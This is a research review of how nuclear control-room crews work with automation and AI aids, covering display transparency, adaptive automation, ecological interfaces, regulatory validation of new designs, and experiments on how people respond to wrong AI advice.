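Skraaning and Jamieson's *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (2019) reports three experiments with licensed crews in a full-scope simulator. In the first two, the displays showed the activity of ordinary automatic devices, such as controllers, interlocks and protections. For example, if an interlock keeps a pump from starting because a valve is shut, an operator using a conventional display gives the command and nothing happens. A transparent display could show that an interlock is active and which valve is responsible. The turbine operators at Oskarshamn lacked this kind of information when a sequence stopped partway.

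These two experiments appeared to confirm that transparency improves human performance. In the third, automation took over executing procedures and had its own displays, and transparency did not show the same benefit. Skraaning and Jamieson concluded that transparency can make up for the hidden influence of automatic devices, but that designers should not assume it will also work for automation that behaves more like another operator.

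Too much information is one possible reason. According to Skraaning and colleagues, a 2009 Halden experiment showed that showing operators what the automation is doing can overload them and distract them from their main tasks. This was probably the third experiment, because Jamieson and Skraaning list transparency among the factors researchers varied in the 2009 study of automated plant start-up. An interlock has only a few conditions to display, but a program that starts a whole plant may act on many components in quick succession, and an operator who tries to follow all of its actions has little attention left for the plant.

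Where the information appears may also matter. An operator already looking at a pump can see a message beside it without having to check a separate automation display. The third experiment used both a different kind of automation and dedicated displays for it, so it cannot show which of the two removed the benefit. Better displays might restore the benefit, but they would have to be tested with crews.

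The best-known framework for deciding what to show is the Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency model, which military researchers developed for people working with intelligent machines. It divides the information into three levels. For a feedwater controller, the first might show the goal ("keep the water level at 12 meters"), the second the reasoning ("opening the valve because the water level is falling") and the third a forecast ("back to normal in three minutes, if the pump keeps running"). The model predicts that people will perform better as designers add levels.

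Skraaning and colleagues reviewed the experiments and found the evidence too inconsistent to validate the model. Task performance and trust sometimes improved as predicted, but not at every level. Effects on workload were mostly weak or absent. Three of the studies reported nothing on situation awareness, one found small improvements and another found none. Designers had also interpreted the levels differently, and some displays mixed information from different levels, so it is unclear whether the experiments tested the same thing. Skraaning and colleagues wanted future studies to include a control condition without the added information.

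The applications were all military decision aids, so the results are not direct evidence about licensed operators. Later reviews of transparency research in general are more favorable, and report that transparency can help people recover when automation fails. But in many of the experiments they cover, people supervised uncrewed vehicles, and the machine's advice was wrong because the weather or the commander's intentions had changed. A person who can read the reasons for the advice may notice an outdated assumption like that, but is less likely to notice a stuck sensor, because the reasons will look correct.

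### Letting the degree of automation change

Showing operators what the automation is doing does not give them more to do. Adaptive automation, which varies how much the machine does, is meant to keep operators involved as well as to manage their workload. In adaptable automation, the operators themselves decide when to make these changes.

In *Adaptive Automation*, O'Hara and Higgins (2020) reviewed the research for the NRC, consulted specialists and visited a company developing such systems for nuclear plants. They found that adaptive automation generally improved task performance and operators' understanding of the automation. It also helped operators recognize and recover from automation failures, but the research on this was limited. The systems worked better when they followed the same etiquette as human crew members, for instance in how they interrupted people. There was little guidance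 for designers or for the regulators who would review their work.

It is difficult to choose what should trigger a change in how much the machine does. *Preliminary Framework for Human-Automation Collaboration* (Oxstrand, Le Blanc and Spielman, 2015) summarizes the same researchers' earlier review for Idaho National Laboratory, which found that two methods consistently improved performance in laboratory studies. One let operators delegate tasks to the machine. The other measured operators' engagement from the electrical activity of the brain, which was too intrusive for a control room. A trigger based on workload would be a problem in a nuclear plant because workload rises after a reactor trip, so the machine would take on more just when the crew most needs to know what is happening.

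The Idaho researchers therefore favored adaptable automation and tested it twice. In the first experiment, undergraduate psychology students ran a simulated process with two product streams, and each student used only one version of the automation. At one point, a pump failed to start automatically when a valve opened, and the student had to run it by hand. Students performed about as well with adaptable automation as with an intermediate version, in which the machine proposed actions and the student chose among them. The students had little training, and the process may have been too simple to show a difference.

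In the second experiment, which used the mock chemical plant, adaptable automation helped only in routine operation. Oxstrand and colleagues concluded that it had provided half the benefits its supporters promise.

This result makes sense if operators delegate work during quiet periods. Delegating makes routine operation easier and has no visible drawback, so when a fault occurs, they may be nearly as detached from the process as if it had been fully automated. Operators who can choose the degree of automation will not necessarily choose the one that prepares them for an unexpected fault. A plant could require them to keep some tasks, but it would then lose some of the benefit of automation during routine operation.

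The Idaho experiments tested only adaptable automation, in simple simulations with people who did not operate nuclear plants, so they do not contradict the favorable review. Oxstrand and colleagues noted that their findings conflicted with earlier studies. The case for adaptive automation in a control room rests mainly on studies of other people and other tasks, and will until experienced operators have tried it in realistic experiments.

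### Displays that show how the process works

Ecological interface design, which Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen proposed in the early 1990s, concerns the plant process rather than the automation, which the remedies so far address. Its displays show the physical relationships that govern the plant, such as the balance between water coming in and steam going out, in a form that operators can grasp at a glance. They are meant to help most in unfamiliar events, when no procedure fits and operators have to reason from how the plant works. The Nordic displays of mass and energy flows used a similar idea.

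Anokhin and Ivkin describe a trial in the full-scope simulator of the Leningrad plant in Russia in *Evaluation of Ecological Interface Design for Supporting Cognitive Activity*. The plant's reactors boil water directly, and four vessels about 30 meters long separate the steam from the remaining water. An automatic controller normally regulates the water level in these vessels, but operators must regulate it by hand at low power or if the controller fails.

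The water level in the vessel can move the opposite way from what an operator expects. If it falls and the operator adds feedwater, the colder water reduces the amount of steam mixed with the water, so the mixture shrinks and the level falls further. If the operator then adds still more water, the level will shoot up, possibly beyond the upper limit, once that water has passed through the reactor and heated up.

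The ecological display showed each vessel as a circle partly filled with blue. The left half of the blue area showed the level over the previous three minutes, and the right half showed a forecast for the next three. Bars above and below the circle showed the steam flowing out and the water flowing in. A line joining the ends of the bars was vertical when the flows balanced, so an operator could see how far to adjust the feedwater without arithmetic.

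Six licensed operators completed four exercises and three realistic scenarios, first with the conventional panels and then with the ecological display. The exercises began with disturbances such as a pump starting by mistake, and the operators had to steady the level by hand. Operators responded sooner with the display in 92 percent of the 42 comparisons and finished sooner in about 80 percent. With the conventional panels, they often walked between the control desk and the meters behind it, pausing to work out what was happening. With the display, most of them stayed at the desk and adjusted the valves continuously.

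They also made fewer serious errors. Mistakes in controlling the level triggered the plant's protection system eight times with the conventional panels, including four full reactor shutdowns. This happened twice with the ecological display, and the reactor did not shut down completely either time.

Every operator had already handled the same disturbance once before using the new display, so practice could explain some of the improvement. The difference in protection activations could also be partly due to chance. By Fisher's exact test, a difference at least this large would occur about 9 percent of the time if the display had no effect and the runs were independent. They were not independent, because the same six people did all of them. The trial is still stronger evidence than most remedies have, because it used licensed operators, a full-scope simulator and events based on the plant's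 own history. Anokhin and Ivkin also cite an earlier full-scope simulator test, which they describe as successful, of ecological displays for the non-nuclear systems of another type of boiling water reactor.

The display helped less in the scenarios, two of which included a failure of the automatic controller. In the exercises, operators knew that the controller was off and acted at once. When it failed in the scenarios, the display gave them a good picture of the process, but nothing showed directly that the controller's commands were wrong, so they had to wait for an imbalance to develop before they could be sure of the failure. Anokhin and Ivkin proposed adding a sign to show when the controller's commands did not match the behavior of the level, which would combine an ecological display with transparency.

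They also found that displaying the flow needed to restore the balance could tempt operators to go straight to it. If that meant a large increase in feedwater, the sudden change could cause the swing in level that the display was supposed to prevent. The forecast would show the swing coming, but an operator in a hurry might ignore it, so the researchers suggested adding a pointer to a safer intermediate target.

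### Practice in manual control

An operator can understand the display and the automation and still be clumsy at the controls. Bainbridge recommended regular practice, which real failures are too rare to provide. For example, if a plant with seven shift teams has one serious automation failure every five years, a given team will face one about every 35 years.

Licensed operators already train in simulators, but researchers do not appear to have tested whether additional manual practice improves how nuclear crews take over from failed automation. Oxstrand and colleagues list training among the factors that can determine whether operators notice a failure and take control. This makes extra practice a plausible remedy but does not show how much is enough. A useful experiment would give some crews extra sessions of manual control, then test all the crews several months later on a failure none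 had rehearsed.

Practice also addresses only part of the out-of-the-loop problem. The participants in Idaho's mock chemical plant were in practice but still handled faults more slowly with automation, probably in part because they had lost track of the process. A crew therefore needs a way to keep track of the plant before the failure as well as the ability to control it afterwards.

Training could also teach crews to predict when automation will fail, for example by having them run the feedwater controller through the conditions in which its rule gives bad results. Loft pointed out that most experiments make automation fail at random, so participants can learn only how often it fails. In the aviation and defense work he had observed, reliability depended on the circumstances, and experienced people learned to predict when they would need to step in. Research on drivers, however, found that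 people may understand automation better if their training concentrates on what they remain responsible for instead of on what the machine cannot do.

Nuclear operators learn mainly to follow procedures. Skraaning and Jamieson suspect that systemic failures require problem solving instead, and question whether procedural training prepares crews for it, though they acknowledge that training is outside their expertise. Practicing the switch to manual control prepares an operator for a controller that stops, but it gives little help in figuring out that a controller is working properly and acting on a false reading.

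## How an aid is tested before it is installed

An aid or remedy that helped crews at one plant may not help at another, so a utility or vendor has to test a new control room design with trained crews before the plant relies on it. In the United States, the NRC reviews both the test and the design work that led up to it.

### The American review

A regulation adopted after the Three Mile Island accident requires a control room to reflect "state-of-the-art human factors principles." The NRC's *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (NUREG-0711) explains how the agency's staff judge whether an applicant has met this requirement. It is guidance, so its recommendations bind an applicant only if a regulation, license or order repeats them.

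NUREG-0711 divides the work into twelve elements. A vendor that wanted to add a diagnostic adviser, for example, would appoint a qualified team and study the problems operators had with similar systems. It would work out which functions keep the plant safe and divide them between people and machines. It would then analyze the resulting tasks, the staff they need and the human actions that matter most to safety. Next, it would design the screens, procedures and training, and test them. After installation, it would check that the installed version matched the tested one, and the plant would keep monitoring its operators' performance.

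The testing has three parts. Task support verification checks that the crew has every alarm, reading and control its tasks require, and no others. Design verification compares the interface with written guidelines. In integrated system validation, trained crews run realistic scenarios on the complete control room design.

The guidelines are in the fourth revision of *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines*, known as NUREG-0700 (O'Hara, Fleger and colleagues, 2026). It has separate sections on alarms, computer-based procedures, automation and degraded equipment, and a new section on how well all the displays and controls work together for the crew. The revision refers reviewers to the 2012 edition of NUREG-0711, which is still current.

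The regulations around these documents are changing. Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors* reports that an optional licensing route called Part 53 took effect on 29 April 2026. On 1 July the NRC also proposed rewriting core parts of the older licensing rules, according to POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. The NRC chairman hoped the commission would review a final version around the end of the year.

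### Why guidelines are not enough

In 1997 the National Research Council accepted the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidelines as a first step, but argued that following them was not enough to ensure safety. Some were too vague to apply, such as "do not overload the operator with too much data," and others were out of date. The council's main objection was that guidelines helped least with the most serious problems. Researchers knew a great deal about desk heights and viewing distances, less about menus and windows, and least about how to keep operators from losing track of the plant when its data is spread over many pages. A display system can have a severe keyhole effect even if every page meets the guidelines.

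The council also distinguished usability from utility. A display is usable if operators can do with it what the designers intended, and useful if it improves on what it replaces. Vendors had told the council that operators helped design their consoles. The council welcomed this but still wanted performance measured, because users sometimes prefer designs that do not help them. It wanted tests with real operators, realistic tasks and data that researchers could analyze statistically.

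Since then, the NRC has described such tests in much more detail. *Integrated System Validation* (O'Hara, Stubler and colleagues, 1997) set out a method for the agency, and later editions of NUREG-0711 gave reviewers detailed criteria. An applicant who submits a test plan now has to include the scenarios, measures and pass criteria, not just a promise to develop them. There is still no general pass mark for a crew. The applicant proposes the criteria and explains the basis for them.

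Not every new aid goes through a full validation. The council wanted an empirical test, scaled to the size of the change, whenever a change affected what operators see or how the system responds to their controls. The NRC accepts that a utility may not need integrated system validation if a modification is likely to have little effect on workload or errors, but that effect can be hard to judge in advance. Salem's new alarm system kept the familiar overhead tiles, so an engineer could easily have considered it a minor change for the operators.

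Some utilities validate only changes to safety systems. Pedro Trueba Alonso of the Spanish engineering company Tecnatom thought this could be too narrow, because changes to other equipment can also alter operators' tasks (workshop paper in OECD NEA, *Human Factors Validation of Nuclear Power Plant Control Room Designs and Modifications*, 2017).

### The validation of Olkiluoto 3

The crew of Olkiluoto 3, a Finnish pressurized water reactor, normally controls the plant entirely from screens. Each operator has eight screens, three large overview screens face the whole room, and a panel with conventional controls serves as a backup. Leitner and Miller (2022) describe the final validation, held in 2019, in *Human Factors Assessment of a New Control Room System*. They worked for the two consultancies that planned and ran the validation, which was intended to be independent of the designers.

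Six licensed crews took part. The standard crew had a supervisor, a reactor operator and a turbine operator, and could call in a safety engineer. The crews did not know which scenarios they would face, and promised in writing not to reveal them to others. The NRC recommends similar precautions. It advises against using members of the design organization, people who took part in earlier tests, or crews chosen because they perform well. It does not set a minimum number of crews.

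The four scenarios covered normal operation, abnormal operation and two emergencies. Each was meant to last three to six hours. The testers added complications such as smoke in the control room, calls from the plant's management, faulty digital controls and a failure of the electronic operating manual. Three crews ran each scenario, making twelve runs in all, with two per crew.

The testers wrote out the expected course of each scenario beforehand. Three human factors specialists and three simulator trainers observed the runs, with one specialist and one trainer assigned to each crew member. The testers also stopped each run three times and took the operators to another room to answer questions.

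| What the testers assessed | How they did it |
|---|---|
| Task performance | Compared the crew's behavior with the expected behavior at four to eight critical points |
| Errors | Recorded omissions and wrong actions, and whether the crew noticed and corrected them |
| Situation awareness | Examined briefings and status reports, and asked about coming tasks and relevant readings |
| Communication | Observed its content and quality |
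| Coordination | Asked operators what their colleagues were doing |
| Workload | Had operators rate their spare mental capacity every 20 minutes, without stopping the run |

**Pass criteria.** To pass any scenario, the crew had to avoid unexpectedly escalating the event, damaging major equipment, or causing a significant delay. Each scenario also had three to five criteria of its own, such as reaching 25 percent power on time or not switching to the backup panel. Requiring crews not to switch is reasonable when the screens are working, but if the screens were misleading, it would penalize a crew for correctly distrusting them.

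The testers recorded deliberate departures from the manual as deviations, not errors. This avoids a weakness of Converse's procedure experiment, which counted looking ahead as an error. To pass, the crew had to correct every serious error. For lesser errors, the testers decided what was acceptable based on the length of the scenario, the number of tasks and the type of procedure. That is sensible, but it gives them some freedom to decide what counts as a pass after seeing the results.

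The NRC tries to limit this freedom by having applicants specify beforehand which measures determine whether the design passes and which only help to explain problems. If the design fails a pass/fail measure, the applicant should correct the problem before the NRC accepts the design, and should generally test the correction with the method that found the problem. The applicant may leave some lesser problems uncorrected if it justifies doing so, but should consider whether they could degrade performance in combination.

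Leitner and Miller reported that the results helped the Finnish regulator judge the plant ready for operation before it permitted fuel loading. They published their method and the lessons they learned, but not the crews' scores, so other researchers cannot tell from the paper how many errors the crews made or whether any aid contributed to them.

Situation awareness was the hardest thing to measure. When testers asked operators for their next task, one might say "raise power to 5 percent" and another "open a particular valve." Both could be right, but the testers could not tell whether the two operators understood the work the same way. Freezing the simulation slightly earlier or later could also change the correct answers. In one scenario, a telephone call was supposed to lead the crew to evacuate the control room, but some crews wanted to leave very quickly and others not at all, because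 they disagreed about how dangerous the simulated situation was.

The testers considered a crew's situation awareness adequate if at least one member understood the plant's state and could act on it. By that standard, the Beznau crew whose supervisor never learned of the steam line break would have passed, because the operators at the panels had dealt with it. The separate questions about colleagues' tasks might have revealed a gap in the crew's awareness, but only if the testers froze the simulation at the right moment.

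Final validation also comes late, and Trueba Alonso warned that its recommendations can be very difficult to carry out if they require large changes to a finished design. He advised designers to test parts of the control room earlier and use the final validation mainly to check how those parts work together.

### Conditions that would reveal harm

A new design can pass validation even if an aid has worsened the crew's performance. For example, a crew might have ten minutes to isolate a leak, and take six with the old panels but nine with a new display. The new design passes, although it has cut the crew's spare time from four minutes to one.

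A test must meet five conditions to reveal the harms seen in experiments and plant events. The NRC's regulation requires specific equipment, such as a safety parameter display, but NUREG-0711 only recommends these test conditions or leaves them optional.

| Condition | Harm it can reveal | Status in NUREG-0711 |
|---|---|---|
| A baseline without the aid | Crews do worse with a working aid | Optional |
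| Scenarios in which the aid is wrong | Crews accept bad advice or miss what the aid omits | Partly recommended |
| Sudden loss of the aid | Crews have trouble taking over | Recommended |
| Measures for the crew as well as individuals | Members lose track of what the others know or are doing | Recommended, without a set measure |
| Crews past the novelty stage | The aid's effects differ once it is familiar | Recommended |

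The NRC says pass criteria can be based on engineering requirements, norms from many earlier systems, expert judgment or comparison with an existing system. A vendor with a completely new plant may have no suitable baseline for comparison. A utility that is modernizing has one, but its operators have used the old panels for years, so a simple comparison favors the old design. Habits from the old panels can also interfere with using the new equipment, and the NRC asks utilities to test for this.

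Scenarios in which the aid is wrong should also be run with crews who don't have the aid, because the same fault might confuse them too. NUREG-0711 recommends including failed sensors and degraded automation, such as a broken steam generator tube when the radiation monitors have also failed. An adviser that relies on rising radiation to detect a broken tube would probably miss it. But the recommended scenarios do not specifically include an aid that gives bad advice while its sensors and software are working as designed, which happened with COMPRO in the cooling case.

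The timing of the wrong advice also matters. *Evolution of Workload Demands of the Control Room With Plant Technology* (Lin, Matthews and colleagues, 2023) describes simulator studies in which operators sometimes coped well with faulty indications. They made errors when they were very busy and had already formed a mistaken picture of the plant, because they did not consider other explanations. A test that introduces bad advice only during a quiet period could therefore miss these errors.

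To test how crews cope when an aid suddenly fails, the NRC recommends scenarios in which alarms, displays, controls or computer-based procedures stop working. Testers at Olkiluoto included one such failure by disabling the electronic manual. To find out whether an aid has made crews dependent on it, researchers would also have to compare those crews with crews who had never used it.

The NRC recommends training crews until their performance has almost stopped changing from one run to the next, and checking this before the validation. Otherwise, clumsiness with new equipment could make a good aid look bad. Operators may also check a new aid's output more carefully at first, which can hide its weaknesses. Training cannot reproduce the trust that builds over several years of correct advice, or the loss of skill over the same period, so only monitoring after installation could detect those effects.

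### What six successes can prove

Suppose that crews fail a scenario with probability *p* and that their results are independent. The probability that *n* crews all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on *p* is the value at which such a run of successes would have only a 5 percent chance of happening:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Crews, all successful | Upper bound on the failure probability |
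|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 6 | 39% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Six successes are therefore compatible with a design that would cause more than one crew in three to fail. The true failure rate may be much lower, but the test alone cannot show that. At Olkiluoto, only three crews ran each scenario, so even if all three had succeeded, the upper limit on the failure rate for that scenario would have been 63 percent. Combining all twelve runs would lower the limit to 22 percent, but this assumes that the scenarios were equally difficult and that each crew's two runs were independent.

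This makes it hard for validation to check what a plant's risk analysis assumes about important human actions, which is one of the NRC's aims. If the analysis assumed that crews fail at an action once in 100 times, 299 crews would have to succeed to confirm it at this level of confidence, about 40 times as many as a plant with seven shift teams has.

A test with six crews is much more likely to expose common problems than rare ones. If a design flaw affects half of all crews, there is a 98 percent chance that it will affect at least one of the six. The chance is 74 percent for a flaw that affects one crew in five, and 26 percent for one that affects one in twenty.

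Measuring how long crews take gives more information than recording only whether they succeed. Suppose six crews take 8, 9, 9, 10, 11 and 13 minutes to complete a task with a 30-minute limit. The average is 10 minutes and the standard deviation is 1.8, so ordinary variation is very unlikely to make a crew miss the limit. The NRC asks applicants to leave a margin because crews may vary somewhat more in a real plant than in the test. But a crew that follows a wrong diagnosis might take 40 minutes, and these six times provide almost no information about how often that would happen.

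The OECD NEA workshop asked participants whether conventional statistical tests were meaningful for control room validation and, if not, what could replace them. A validation with six crews is best understood as a search for serious design problems. It can give a regulator good reason to reject a design, but much weaker reason to believe that failures will be rare.

### Larger sources of data

Researchers in human reliability analysis, who estimate how often people make errors, can get larger samples by counting individual tasks instead of whole scenarios. The Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute does this in its HuREX program, using records of crews in training simulators. For example, if 20 crews each read a value from a display 50 times and made four errors altogether, the error rate would be 0.4 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.1 to 1.0 percent, assuming the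 readings were independent. If the same crews each completed one scenario successfully, the upper bound on the failure probability would still be 14 percent.

Such records could show whether operators misread one kind of display more often than another, and give a validation team norms to compare its crews with. They are less useful for predicting how a whole crew will perform. At an error rate of 0.4 percent, a crew following a procedure with 100 readings would make at least one misreading about a third of the time. The outcome then depends on whether someone catches the error, which depends on how the crew communicates and what else its members can see. The rate for single readings also does not show how often a crew will settle on the wrong diagnosis.

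Idaho National Laboratory has taken another approach, running experiments on a simplified simulator that people can learn quickly. Both students and operators can take part, so researchers can recruit enough people to compare several versions of an aid, including one that gives wrong advice. But students do not know what a plant looks like when it is running normally, have not learned to work as a control room crew, and may trust or ignore an aid for different reasons than operators would. A simplified plant also gives participants fewer places to look for evidence that contradicts the aid.

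Lin and colleagues reported some evidence against this objection from an NRC-sponsored program at the University of Central Florida. In one study, 30 experienced operators used conventional panels, and in another, 71 students used touchscreens. Both groups worked in crews of three and followed a simplified version of an emergency procedure on paper. Average workload was 28 out of 100 for the operators and 31 for the students, and the two groups gave broadly similar ratings for most kinds of mental demand. Lin and colleagues concluded that the tasks had a strong enough effect to produce consistent results at different levels of expertise.

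The similarity between the groups is only partly reassuring. The students rated their frustration at 34, compared with 18 for the operators. The groups also used different equipment, so an easier interface could have compensated for the students' inexperience. People who find a task equally demanding may still make different errors.

The National Research Council was optimistic about simplified simulators and reported that their results carried over well to complete systems in other industries. However, the study it cited examined how well skills learned in a computer game transferred to flying, not whether a test on a simple simulator correctly predicts how an aid will affect experts.

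A test with students can be useful even if they perform worse than operators, but only if the aid affects both groups in the same way. Suppose an adviser reduces students' diagnostic errors from 20 to 10 percent because it shows them what to look for. Operators, who already know what to look for, might go from 4 to 5 percent because they check less. Testing only students would then make the aid look helpful even though it made licensed crews worse. To detect this, researchers would have to test both groups with and without the same aid, but each group in Lin and colleagues' comparison used only one interface.

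## Artificial intelligence in control work

Most of the aids described so far follow rules that engineers wrote and can inspect. When vendors say artificial intelligence (AI), they now usually mean machine learning, in which a program derives its own rules from examples. Large language models, the best-known kind, learn to produce text by training on huge amounts of it. In late 2026, American nuclear plants were using AI mainly to find and write documents. Programs that might advise a control room crew were mostly plans, prototypes or laboratory experiments.

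### Paperwork first

IEEE Spectrum reported in October 2026 that nearly all 94 operating American reactors had gained access to AI tools that year and most had begun using them. The Russian technology site iXBT summarized the report in *Действующие ядерные реакторы США подключили к ИИ* (2026).

Much of the spread came from NIVA, a virtual assistant that the startup Atomic Canyon launched in August. Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) reported that major industry groups had helped develop it and that the chip maker Nvidia was investing in the company. According to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet*, one part of NIVA uses regulatory guides, industry standards and technical reports to answer plain-language questions, and another searches for past events that resemble a current problem. Atomic Canyon's models were trained on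 53 million pages of nuclear documents. The company had earlier worked with Diablo Canyon in California, which Oak Ridge National Laboratory calls the first American nuclear plant to use generative AI, meaning programs that produce new text or images.

Plants must document incidents, corrective actions and regulatory compliance, which creates a great deal of paperwork for such programs to handle. Specialists who know the records well are also becoming scarcer. Atomic Canyon's chief executive, Trey Lauderdale, did not expect AI to replace the people who decide how to run a reactor. He said the risks and strict regulation would keep people involved for the foreseeable future.

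Cipher News' *Nuclear AI* reports that Blue Wave AI Labs installed tools at two Constellation plants, and that the Energy Department credits them with saving millions of dollars per reactor per year. These savings do not measure how well crews perform.

An AI tool that only drafts documents can still affect a control room indirectly. Cowboy State Daily's *Is AI Safe Enough To Develop Nuclear Power?* (2026) describes how Jackson Harter's team at Idaho National Laboratory uses AI to draft regulatory and safety documents. Harter said it could get an expert "between 70 and 90% of the way there," but that the expert had to examine the result and remained responsible for it. If a plant drafted emergency procedures this way, a reviewer who caught 95% of the 40 mistakes in a draft would leave two in the procedures the crew used. Reviewers have more time than operators do during an accident, and they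 can test the procedure in a simulator. But they are checking reasoning they did not do themselves, the difficulty Woods identified for users of diagnostic advisers.

### Nearer the controls

In August 2026, Nuclearn, an AI company whose products are used at dozens of reactors, announced a partnership with the simulator manufacturer GSE Solutions (Nuclearn, 2026). GSE will add AI tools to its simulators so that instructors can write scenarios in ordinary language and get automatic summaries of a crew's performance. Nuclearn separately plans to use simulator data to build several products, including "AI-assisted operator decision support." The announcement does not specify what advice operators would get or how the companies would test it with crews. Atomic Canyon is also working on a troubleshooting assistant, with a pilot planned for later in 2026, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

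Argonne National Laboratory helped develop the Computerized Operator Support System. Its engineers have also combined an existing diagnostic tool, PRO-AID, with generative AI, according to Enlit World's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems*. They aim to present diagnostic information clearly enough for operators to find and fix problems faster.

Operators might also use a chat window to ask a language model about the plant's current status instead of collecting the values by hand. Yamani, Jackson and colleagues (2025) give this example in *Trustworthiness and Trust*, which reviews research on what makes people trust AI, as a first step toward designing such an interface.

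*AutoGraph* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2025), from Tsinghua University in China, describes software that carries out procedures on a full-scope simulator of the HTR-PM, a Chinese plant with two gas-cooled reactors. The researchers recorded where people clicked and used the recordings to build a map of the interface that includes each button's name, screen position and page. The software matches a written step to a path through this map, then clicks the buttons.

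Xiao and colleagues report that AutoGraph significantly reduced the time needed to complete tasks in a test with six graduate students. The students tried five tasks of four to seven steps each, with a reward for the fastest. The tasks were short and known, so this was a modest test. It doesn't show whether a licensed crew would notice if AutoGraph clicked the wrong button, or know where it had stopped if it failed halfway.

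### Advice in a simulated chemical plant

*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) describes a European project's test of an AI adviser in a simulated formaldehyde plant. The 92 participants were mostly master's students in chemical engineering, with some staff who knew the process. They were split into four groups of 23. The first group had ordinary alarms and paper procedures. The second also had alarm prioritization, the third had prioritization and on-screen procedures, and the fourth had both of these and the AI adviser.

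The adviser used a probabilistic model, built from expert knowledge and the physics of the plant, to identify the fault and select the relevant part of the procedure. If that part called for setting a controller, a second program, which had learned by trial and error on the simulation, suggested an exact value. As a safeguard, if the value fell outside the first model's reasonable range, participants saw only the range.

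The table compares the group that had the adviser with the group that had everything else.

| Scenario | Significant differences with the adviser |
|---|---|
| A pressure controller fails (easy) | Faster reaction and recovery, fewer alarms, fewer procedures opened |
| The main nitrogen supply fails (medium) | Faster reaction and recovery, more accurate settings, fewer alarms, less serious consequences |
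| Reactor cooling fails, with a flood of alarms (hard) | More alarms acknowledged |

The improvements in speed are too consistent to be due to chance. They may be partly because the adviser could warn of a fault before the first alarm, which gave its users a head start. The researchers also rated overall performance in the first two scenarios by recovery time, so the better ratings are not separate evidence. The proportion of participants who failed to bring the plant under control did not differ significantly in any scenario.

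The adviser barely helped in the hard scenario, which most closely resembles a reactor accident. Participants with the adviser appear to have kept the reactor under control for a shorter time, though this result was borderline (p = 0.06). Only a worker in the plant could repair the fault, so there may have been less that good advice could achieve. By contrast, the group with alarm prioritization failed less often than the group with ordinary alarms (p = 0.034), although its settings matched the procedure less closely.

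*Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 47 participants from the same project, apparently including many of the same people, and averaged each person's results over the three scenarios. Participants with the adviser again reacted faster and reported less workload than those without it. But they scored lower on situation awareness and overall performance, and they left the plant in about the same state.

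These results are harder to interpret than those of Amazu and colleagues. Abbas and colleagues compared the group averages without testing whether the differences were significant, and they claim in the paper's summary that situation awareness increased. The lower overall performance also conflicts with the better ratings in the larger analysis, perhaps because the average included the hard scenario. Still, Qing and colleagues also found faster work and less awareness with computer-based procedures. The cause may be similar, because eye tracking showed that participants with the adviser looked mostly at its suggestions and less at the full procedure. Those who thought it important to check the advice opened more of the plant diagrams.

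Neither analysis shows how people handle bad advice. Abbas and colleagues treated the suggested control values as the best possible ones and found that participants who departed from them took longer to recover. We would expect this if the suggestions were right. The result would have been more informative if some suggestions had been wrong.

None of the participants was a licensed nuclear operator. Abbas and colleagues also cite an earlier nuclear experiment in which 32 graduate students used a support system to choose the right procedure for an abnormal event. The system reduced both errors and decision time by 25 percent, but the students were not licensed operators either.

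### When the advice is wrong

Medicine offers better evidence because researchers have deliberately given qualified people wrong advice. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

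| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists were less affected, but even the most experienced were right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Every image came with a suggestion, so the figures do not show how the radiologists would have done alone or whether the aid would help on balance. Nearly a third of the later suggestions were wrong, which is far more than a plant would accept, but people may check a more accurate aid even less.

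Another experiment, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, compared radiography students with qualified radiographers. AI feedback improved accuracy overall, although the AI performed poorly. When the AI was wrong, the students' accuracy fell by 9.6 percent and the radiographers' by 4.3 percent. If nuclear operators follow the same pattern, wrong advice would reduce their accuracy too, but by less than experiments with students suggest.

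Wrong advice can also have lasting effects. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified images of dark and light cells, and a simulated AI system was consistently wrong about one type of image. Participants misclassified those images 35 percent of the time with the AI's advice, compared with 4 percent for those without advice. A warning that the AI could make mistakes lowered the rate only to 32 percent. In the second phase, which tested whether people had absorbed the AI's error, the rates were 24 percent without the warning, 15 percent with it, and 6 percent for those who never had advice.

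*Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* likewise found that people kept making an AI's mistakes after they lost its help. It suggests that they may have learned a new way to classify the images from the AI's output, which is more serious than missing the aid. Operators' years of training should protect them from learning a false rule quickly. The protection is weaker for rare faults they have seen only a few times, especially if the AI adviser is also part of their training.

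Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports another study that linked inaccurate AI to bad decisions. The researchers argued that good AI performance and brief training are not enough, and that organizations should test people and algorithms together when the technology performs well, moderately and badly. Woods made a similar argument about expert systems in 1985.

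### Which earlier findings carry over

The expert system that Roth and colleagues studied made the technician collect data for it. With a chat interface, the operator asks questions and the program collects the data. This largely eliminates the typing errors and vague test instructions, but the operator has to judge a conclusion without having gathered the evidence. An operator can test an idea, as the more successful technicians did, by asking "Which readings don't fit a broken tube?", but one who asks only "What is wrong?" is nearly as passive as a technician who follows instructions.

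The communication problems at Beznau should recur with AI assistants in nearly the same form, because they came from giving one person information that the rest of the crew could not hear. If the supervisor and the turbine operator each consult an assistant privately, neither learns what the other asked or was told. A shared display could reduce the problem, and so could a rule that operators read important answers aloud, though reading aloud would use up some of the time the assistant saves.

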